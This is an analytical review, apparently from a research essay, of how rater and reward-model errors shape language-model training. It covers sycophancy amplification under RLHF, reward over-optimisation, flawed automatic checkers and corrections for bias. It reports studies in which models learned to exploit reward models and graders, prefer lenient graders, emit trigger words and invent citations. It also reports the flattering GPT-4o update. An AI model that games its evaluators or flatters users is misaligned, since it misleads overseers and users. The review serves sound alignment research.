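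The penalty therefore discourages rare behaviour much more than common behaviour. This supports Davis's view that feedback training is unlikely to make a chatbot openly threaten its raters. The penalty offers little protection against flattery, unsupported confidence or popular misconceptions, which are all common in ordinary text.

Davis concludes that the question is empirical. We can learn little about a pretrained network given limited feedback by asking what a perfect learner would do with unlimited optimisation. He cites a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which human raters preferred summaries produced after moderate training to those produced after too much. Developers could see the problem and stop training earlier.

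Wentworth objects that human raters were also the judges in that experiment, so it could not have detected errors that the raters shared. If raters reward detailed citations but have no time to check them, a model can learn to invent citations while its ratings go up. It could also learn to repeat a falsehood that both raters and developers believe. To find such failures, researchers need a better standard than the training labels.

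The Cold Takes appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* give another reason for caution about experiments. Models at the time lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation needed to pursue ratings deliberately, so their good behaviour was weak evidence about more capable models. This is a weaker reason to dismiss experiments on later models, and it doesn't show how those models would behave.

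### Do models learn general facts about their evaluators?

Weak-to-strong experiments provide the independent standard that Wentworth asks for, because researchers know the correct answers. He read rough figures off the graphs by Burns and colleagues for one combination of models. The supervisor was right on about 60% of the questions. The student agreed with the supervisor on about 90% of the questions the supervisor got right and 70% of those the supervisor got wrong. The student therefore disagreed with a correct answer on 0.1 × 60% = 6% of all questions and agreed with a wrong one on 0.7 × 40% = 28%. On this reading, most of the student's errors came from copying.

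But the student would probably have got some of those questions wrong even with correct labels, because hard questions are hard for both models. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that the student could otherwise answer. With different models and tasks, they found a copying rate of 28%, which is much lower than 70% but still substantial.

Neither result shows what the students learned about their supervisors. The students might have learned many small regularities without anything like a general aim of matching the supervisor's verdict. To look for a general aim, researchers can train a model to exploit some of an evaluator's weaknesses and see whether it exploits others.

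In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on documents that attributed invented biases to reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. The finished model also exploited the rest, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

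Description length may explain this. If the researchers train a model on about fifty biases and each takes 20 bits to state, listing them separately takes about 1,000 bits. A model that has already learned what reward models supposedly rate highly can replace the list with one rule, "do whatever reward models rate highly", which might take a few dozen bits. That rule also covers the biases that the researchers held back from training.

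The experiment shows that a language model can combine what it has read about evaluators with what training rewards, and apply the result in new situations. It doesn't show that ordinary preference labels would have this effect. The documents also described the biases held back from training, so the model never had to discover a weakness. The training examples had little in common except that they exploited reward models, which made the model unusually likely to learn that general rule. In ordinary labels, most of the preferred answers are better, and "give a good answer" explains them at least as briefly as "exploit the evaluator" does.

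The documents are somewhat realistic, though, because real language models can read articles about raters who favour long, confident or flattering answers. But the training of real models does not consistently reward them for using every such weakness. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective worked out its general aim.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, found similar generalisation with less preparation. They trained models on about a thousand answers that exploited a flawed scoring method on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and short programs. The models went on to exploit other scoring methods, and tended to prefer less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. Habits about length or layout are hard to accept as an explanation for this preference, since it concerns the grader and not the answer.

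However, the training examples showed the models how to exploit a scoring method that the prompt described. A rater's occasional mistakes are a much weaker signal, because they are mixed with correct judgments and nobody tells the model which judgments were mistakes or why the rater made them.

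## What happens to each kind of error when a model is optimised against it?

Training pushes a policy towards high-scoring answers whether or not the policy has learned anything general about how its evaluator works. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so many random errors cancel, but optimisation then selects the answers with the highest scores. Some of these score highly because they are good, some because they have a feature that raters favour, and some because the reward model happens to be wrong about them.

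### How a small tilt grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse the effect of one favoured feature, agreement with a user's false belief. They assume the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises KL divergence from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation.

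Suppose 20% of the original model's answers agree with a false belief, the other 80% correct it, and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. Optimisation at strength 1 multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e, or about 2.72. Their combined weight rises from 0.20 to 0.54 while that of the corrections stays at 0.80, so their share becomes 0.54/1.34, or about 40%. With the same bonus, their share is 65% at strength 2 and 93% at strength 4.

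The general result is a theorem about covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. If g is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, then

change in the share of agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr),

with both terms calculated over the original model's answers. In the example this is 0.275/1.344, or 20 percentage points. If the reward model's errors are spread alike over agreeing and correcting answers, and nothing else separates the two groups, the covariance is zero. The share then stays at 20%, however large the errors are and however hard the developer optimises.

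Random flips in the labels shrink a systematic bias without removing it. With 20% of labels flipped, a reward gap of one unit shrinks to 0.57, and at optimisation strength 1, agreement rises to 31% instead of 40%. But the flips also shrink the reward for quality, and a developer who optimises harder to make up for that also increases agreement again.

At low optimisation strength, the group of answers with the higher average reward gains share. At high strength, the result depends more on the few highest scores, which can favour the other group. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and their share rises from 20% to 27% at strength 0.5. At strength 2, their share falls below 1%, because the few corrections that score 5 now have most of the weight.

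Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to link the average reward gap to the raters' preferences. It is the average of log(p / (1 − p)) over pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction, where p is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the statistic equals the gap in average reward. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive if the statistic is positive and large enough compared with the error of fit.

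Counting wins isn't enough to predict whether weak optimisation will make agreement more common. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the mixed pairs, but the statistic is about −0.1, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

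Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions. In some prompts the user added a remark such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The answers generated to support the user had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and results were similar across the three reward models.

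The reward favoured correction on most prompts, and the problem is the large minority where it didn't. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their stance, and the researchers did not control for this. Agreement was also not always a mistake, since the user suggests the right answer in some of the listed prompts, and one example asks for the model's favourite colour.

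The next test used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If 20% of answers agree and agreement outweighs every other difference in score, the winner agrees with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four answers and 97% for sixteen. The researchers measured the reward's tilt on one model's answers, grouped the prompts by its direction, and applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive tilt and rarer on the others. The same reward model defined the groups and picked the winners, so this mainly confirms that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's.

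They also compared a public model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found the latter more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show that the measured tilt caused the difference.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing answers and corrections. In the first example, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is one unit and the share returns to 20%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the original model, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. But Shapira and colleagues only derived the penalty and did not train a model with it. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy may learn to fool, and has to know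 which of the user's beliefs are false.

### Selection finds random errors too

Random error can waste much of the effort to improve quality during optimisation, even though it leaves the share of agreement unchanged. The covariance theorem does not rule out this waste.

A finished reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Its accidental errors therefore stay attached to particular answers, just as the wrong entry for problem 812 stays in the checker's answer key. A search for high scores will tend to find answers whose scores these errors raise.

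Suppose that score = quality + error, with both parts independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Because the two parts vary equally, an answer with a score of s has an expected quality of s/2, so on average half of any apparent gain is error. The table shows the average winner of best-of-N selection in this case. The last column is for a different reward model, which is exactly right except that it adds ten points to one answer in 1,000, chosen at random.

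| Answers compared | Winner's score, equal variances | Winner's quality, equal variances | Winner's quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

When the variances are equal, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than it would with a perfect score. When errors are rare and large, selection works well at first. But among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the ten extra points, and such an answer is nearly always selected, whatever its quality.

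If an evaluator makes a new random error at each judgment, scoring the winning answer again can reveal that its first score was inflated. In the equal-variance case with 100 answers, the second score would average 1.8 instead of 3.5. Averaging sixteen fresh scores for each answer before choosing would make about 94% of the gain real. A fixed reward model would repeat its error and give the winner 3.5 every time, so neither rescoring nor averaging would help.

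A length bonus that varied as much as the random error would do the same damage within a single prompt, since half of the gain in score would come from length. Across prompts, though, the winners chosen for their length are all long, so a policy trained on them learns to write long answers everywhere. Winners chosen because of unrelated errors share no such feature, so what a policy learns from one is little use on the next prompt.

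### Over-optimised summaries and heavy tails

However, a reward model's accidental errors can follow a pattern even if the raters' mistakes did not. In the 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, where people liked summaries less after too much training, the most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Raters are unlikely to have preferred either. The reward model had probably been trained on few summaries like these and scored them too highly by accident. An error confined to one summary would have done little harm, but a policy can add the same phrase to any summary.

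Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the large one to score the results. As optimisation increased, the large model's scores first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the scores roughly followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline. Because the large model's scores were defined as the truth, the decline came from the smaller models' errors and would occur even with unbiased raters.

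Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain such a decline, since quality never falls in the equal-variance case. The errors must be larger at the extremes or more common among bad answers. Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied the first possibility and proved that if errors are heavy-tailed (huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with little KL divergence and almost no gain in quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the policy. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring about random error but not about bias.

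### Automatic checkers that err at random

More recent experiments often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is useful for studying errors because an experimenter can start with a correct checker and add mistakes of a chosen kind.

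If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of anything else about the answer, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With 20% of each kind of error, J is 0.6, and the policy should still learn the right thing, but more slowly. At J = 0, the reward carries no information, and below zero, wrong answers earn reward more often than right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this sort of model to correct training for known or estimated error rates. The correction improved reasoning with both artificial and real checker errors.

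*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it rose to 75.9%.

The tolerance has limits. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Another study found that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups of answers to the same question lowered them by less than two. Random errors can also lower the final result if the developer trains for a fixed time or penalises KL divergence, because a weaker signal then moves the policy less.

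### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, improved from about 20% correct to about 90% when trained with an accurate checker.

| The checker's mistake | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
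| Randomly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

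In one comparison, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

The two kinds of consistent error have different effects because the policy has to do different things to earn a reward. If the checker rejects correct answers in some format, the policy has to change the format and still be correct. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the policy no longer has to be correct. Once nearly every answer earns a reward, the policy has no differences in reward to learn from and stops improving.

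"Certainly" and "python" are equally short rules, so description length alone would not predict which does more harm. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what else is in the answers containing each word. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly did the sum properly, whereas those that mentioned Python contained code and an invented output, such as −33.054 for the problem above, where the correct answer is 79.637. The researchers measured this as a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are by the correct standard.

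The other factor was how often the policy used the phrase before training. Frequent phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse, while rare ones became rarer during training and did little harm. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the rewards for correct answers, which did not reinforce phrases that went with worse answers. Training can only reinforce what a policy already does at least occasionally, so some short, systematic errors remain harmless with one policy, though another may exploit them.

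The error rate predicted the final results poorly. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker that accepted answers close to the correct one so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side, either too high or too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors rewarded the policy for shifting its answers in one direction, which errors on both sides had not done.

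Similar collapses happen without planted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted openings typical of careful reasoning, and a policy trained against it came to write just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. In the survey, rule-based answer checkers erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges more often erred by accepting wrong ones. A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can thus be worse to train against.

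Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also prove that what can be observed during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts.

### Wrong entries in the answer key

Some checker mistakes happen every time but follow no rule that carries over to other problems. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies a naturally occurring example. MBPP, a standard set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs always pass them. Another project wrote about a hundred extra tests for each task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, with five runs using the original tests and five using the extra ones, each for 400 steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to judge both versions on new tasks.

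The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, however, the model trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 on the gap. Nearly half of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded were actually wrong, and the rest were counted only because of quirks in the extra tests.

The share of wrong programs that earned rewards held steady almost from the start of training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so the policy seems to have kept making old mistakes rather than learning to look for gaps in the tests. This is what one would expect if a wrong program for one task does not help with the next. But the models were small and the training was short, and a stronger policy might discover what weak tests have in common.

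Wrong answer keys can do more damage when their errors resemble those of the model being trained. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The corrections for random errors did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

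### Rewards from a coin toss

If rewards are random, J is zero and the policy should learn nothing. But Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on newer competition problems.

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers, which the training makes easier to retrieve. Another explanation is clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the probability of an answer. Clipping can favour answers to which the model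 already gave a high probability, even if the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a more general account, in which the prompt brings out some useful behaviour and random updates sometimes reinforce it. In its experiment, an OLMo-2 model received random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, although there was no such problem.

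The dispute is unsettled, but it weakens the evidence that models tolerate noisy rewards, because a model can improve on a test without learning anything from the rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

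OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift". In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

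An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point from an answer that agrees with the user, and users' ratings add 1.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, agreement loses 0.5 points overall, and at strength 1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 13%. With equal weights and the same user bias, agreement gains 0.25 points and the share rises to 24%.

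This fits the account by Shapira and colleagues but does not test it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But if users' ratings favour agreeable answers, extra agreement will look like an improvement in a trial that relies on similar ratings, however many users take part. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

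## Can systematic errors be told apart from the truth and removed?

Collecting more judgments helps with errors that differ from one judge to the next, but not with errors that the judges share.

Suppose each rater picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time, independently of the other raters. A majority vote among five raters is then wrong about 16% of the time, and among 25 raters about 2%. Now suppose every rater makes the same mistake on 10% of the items, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident. The majority is wrong about all of those items, however many raters vote.

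Keeping only the items on which raters agree can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose five raters label 1,000 items and all make the same error on 100 of them. The majority label is wrong on about 247 items. If a developer keeps only the items on which all five raters agree, about 151 right labels and 2 wrong ones remain from the 900 ordinary items, along with all 100 shared errors. The error rate rises from 25% to 40% because raters agree more often on the items where they share an error than on the others.

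Raters may share an error because they work under the same conditions. The strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect in raters could carry over from labeling harmful content one day to comparing chatbot answers the next, or it could come from distressing material in the comparison work itself. If raters' states varied around a stable average, the effect would act like extra noise, but if a strained state were common for months, it would shift the average label even if no rater influenced another.

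The paper reports no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, and preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier. A direct test would have the same raters judge similar pairs, assigned at random, before and after stressful work.

### Choices alone don't separate preferences from biases

A developer who knows all the raters' habits still has to decide which ones are errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. They argue that people's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to tell which habits are errors.

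Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Any reward function is then possible, because there is always a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The usual way out of such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. But these three explanations of a rater's choices are all very simple, given the choices themselves:

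- The rater wants nothing, and the planner produces these choices regardless.
- The rater wants to make exactly these choices, and plans perfectly.
- The rater wants to avoid exactly these choices, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

The proof compares description lengths. A person's planner and reward function together determine their behaviour, so describing the two takes at least about as many bits as describing the behaviour. If the behaviour takes 100,000 bits, each of the three absurd explanations might take 100,050. A sensible explanation, such as "she wants accurate answers but is too easily impressed by length", also has to specify which part of the behaviour is a mistake and how large the mistake is. If that takes another 5,000 bits, a simplicity prior strongly favours the absurd explanations. More labels don't change this, because all the explanations predict the same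 choices.

A fourth explanation reverses the signs of both the sensible reward function and its planner. A rater who wants good answers and usually succeeds makes the same choices as one who wants bad answers and usually fails. This explanation is about as long as the sensible one, but an AI that acted on it would pursue the opposite of what the rater wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such cases to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so that no data can change their relative probability. We can use either theory to make predictions, but the choice between preferences matters because the AI has to act on one of them.

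Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, but they only conjecture that sensible ones are longer. Their evidence is that judgments of rationality require many details that behaviour doesn't supply. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's biases would have to include such differences. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

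The theorem also treats explanations as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant, though even a 20-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about a million times more probable. The lengths also depend on the choice of language, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If running time counts as well as length, it is still a simple explanation that the rater wants nothing. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each absurd explanation makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out the three explanations in the list, but not mixtures of them or the explanation with reversed signs.

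### Assumptions and evidence from outside the choices

One reply is to assume, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, that people usually choose what they prefer, with some noise. This assumption rules out a rater who wants bad answers but usually fails to choose them. However, the formula treats every regular preference, including any bias towards length, as part of what the raters value.

A learner can know exactly how much length affects the raters' choices without knowing whether the raters overvalue length or length is part of what they want. Telling these two cases apart requires an additional assumption.

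Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think a few may be enough to infer the rest from data. In work they discuss, Evans and colleagues assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate them together with a person's preferences. Another method starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adapts the planner to fit systematic mistakes. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some normative assumptions.

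Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob. She may be betting because she wants his money and thinks she will win, or because she wants to flatter him and thinks she will lose. If we could inspect her reasoning, we might find that she calculates the odds from the cards and bets when they favour her, or that she judges Bob's confidence and bets when he seems likely to win. But identifying which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob also requires assumptions.

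For many evaluator errors, the assumption is easy to accept. If a developer asks raters for accurate answers, and we assume that accuracy is what counts, then looking up an invented citation they approved shows their mistake. It is harder to check whether a preference for lists is a mistake. Errors can therefore still be removed despite the theorem, but the information needed to identify them has to come from outside the choices. Li and Cai's result that unlabelled data can't show which supervisor to trust has a similar consequence.

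### Penalising a feature by name

If a developer decides that a feature gets too much reward, the simplest remedy is to subtract points for it. The penalty for agreement described earlier does this, and retraining on counterfactual pairs has a similar effect. Both can overcorrect, as retraining did with lists.

Penalising one unwanted feature can also lead optimisation to change another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of each answer, and trained four models with each penalty.

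After training, they asked the models factual questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals where they matter most.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
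| Average stated confidence | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones when the user objected | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

The larger penalty shortened answers by 17%, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points and stated confidence rose by four. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% of the time with it. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain these changes.

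Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already favour answers that sound confident. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether confidence influenced the reward more after the penalty. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell, so the penalty may also have done other damage. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the effects of the smaller penalty were uncertain.

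The results for sycophancy show that a correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that a model will substitute one for the other. In a separate analysis of 14,375 chatbot answers about personal conflicts, answers that endorsed a person whom Reddit users had judged at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so one might expect a penalty on length to favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, the models did not become reliably more likely to give in when a user objected.

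### A correction can look successful on a fixed test

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give the same result whether the correction improves the policy or harms it, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

Their example has three features: length, a second irrelevant feature, and true quality. The reward model adds them up, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three are unrelated in the test set, but length may be correlated with either of the others in the policy's own answers. The table shows the effects of the correction for four policies at one strength of optimisation.

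| Covariance of length with the second feature | Covariance of length with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | −0.5 | slightly below 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing the reward for length improves quality if the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. Neither correlation appears in the test set, so its results are the same in all four rows.

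Lamparth and colleagues' definition of substitution includes any change in an irrelevant feature that was not targeted, not only cases where one bias replaces another. They therefore count the third row as substitution, although the second feature becomes rarer there. Reversing the sign of the covariance would make that feature more common instead.

The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but in practice such tests provide some information. Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results after best-of-N selection and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

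Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One estimates how score varies with length across the answers to all prompts and subtracts that trend. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correlation also often changed sign, so reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones.

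The correction had mixed effects on quality. The corrected selections won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones, depending on the reward model. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one reward model and changed by less than one point with the others.

The second correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. On the general instructions, it reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models. Its selections won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of the models but only 46.2% for the fifth. Some of the researchers who ran this test had also developed the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, the results show that a correction aimed at one named feature can often help.

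A developer can check whether a correction has worked by comparing the policy's answers before and after it, measuring both their quality and the features that might have changed. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported everything needed for this comparison. Even a full comparison covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

If correcting for length lowers the quality of the answers, a weaker correction may help to find the reason. If removing half of the reward for length improves the answers but removing all of it harms them, the full correction was too strong. If even small corrections harm the answers, length was probably a useful sign of quality.

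### Correcting many biased labels with a few clean ones

A small set of clean labels can correct a bias that nobody has identified. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 comparisons and picks the longer answer in 68% of them. On 400 other comparisons, which careful human raters also label, the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and the humans pick it 58% of the time. The judge seems to favour length by 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 56%.

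In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to training language models. They correct the gradient, the direction in which the labels push the model's parameters, rather than a single percentage. On the cleanly labelled examples, they calculate the gradient once from the human labels and once from the AI labels. The difference estimates the bias of the AI labels in every parameter, so the developer doesn't have to know whether the bias concerns length, flattery or something else.

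Earlier methods added this correction in full. That removes the bias on average, but a correction based on few labels is noisy, and more AI labels can't reduce its noise below a certain level. ABC-Align therefore accepts some bias in return for less noise. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight for the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient, n is the number of clean labels in a training step, and S measures how much the gradients from human labels vary in ways that the AI labels don't predict. The bias that remains is (1 − a)B. With S = 1 and n = 100, the formula gives:

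| Bias of the AI labels | Weight of the correction | Remaining bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

A full correction would give an expected squared error of 0.01 in every row. The method's error is much lower than that when the AI labels are nearly unbiased and about the same when they are very biased. A developer doesn't know B or S, so ABC-Align estimates the weights during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods of this kind in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

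The method is designed to leave a small bias almost untouched, because correcting it would add more error than it removes. This is sensible for a single training step, but over many steps random errors partly cancel while the remaining bias adds up. A developer more worried about bias than noise may prefer a larger weight or more clean labels.

The correction also requires clean labels that don't share the AI judge's bias. If the human raters like lists as much as the judge does, the two gradients agree about lists and the bias stays. Human preference labels can therefore correct the judge's departures from human judgment, but not the errors it shares with people. The clean examples must resemble the rest of the data too. If they include no medical questions, the correction may miss the judge's preference for overconfident medical advice.

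### Learning when to trust a weak teacher

Clean labels can also help decide which other labels to discard. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a small language model, the teacher, to label questions for a larger one, the student. On questions with known answers, they train a small additional network, the trust function, to predict whether the teacher is right. Its input is the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. They then use the trust function to score the teacher's labels on new questions, and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

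In one test, the trust function was trained on a broad collection of multiple-choice questions and then scored labels for five other question sets. About 98% of the labels it selected were correct. The table gives the accuracy of two students after training on labels chosen in different ways. Their teachers were 43.1% and 52.6% accurate.

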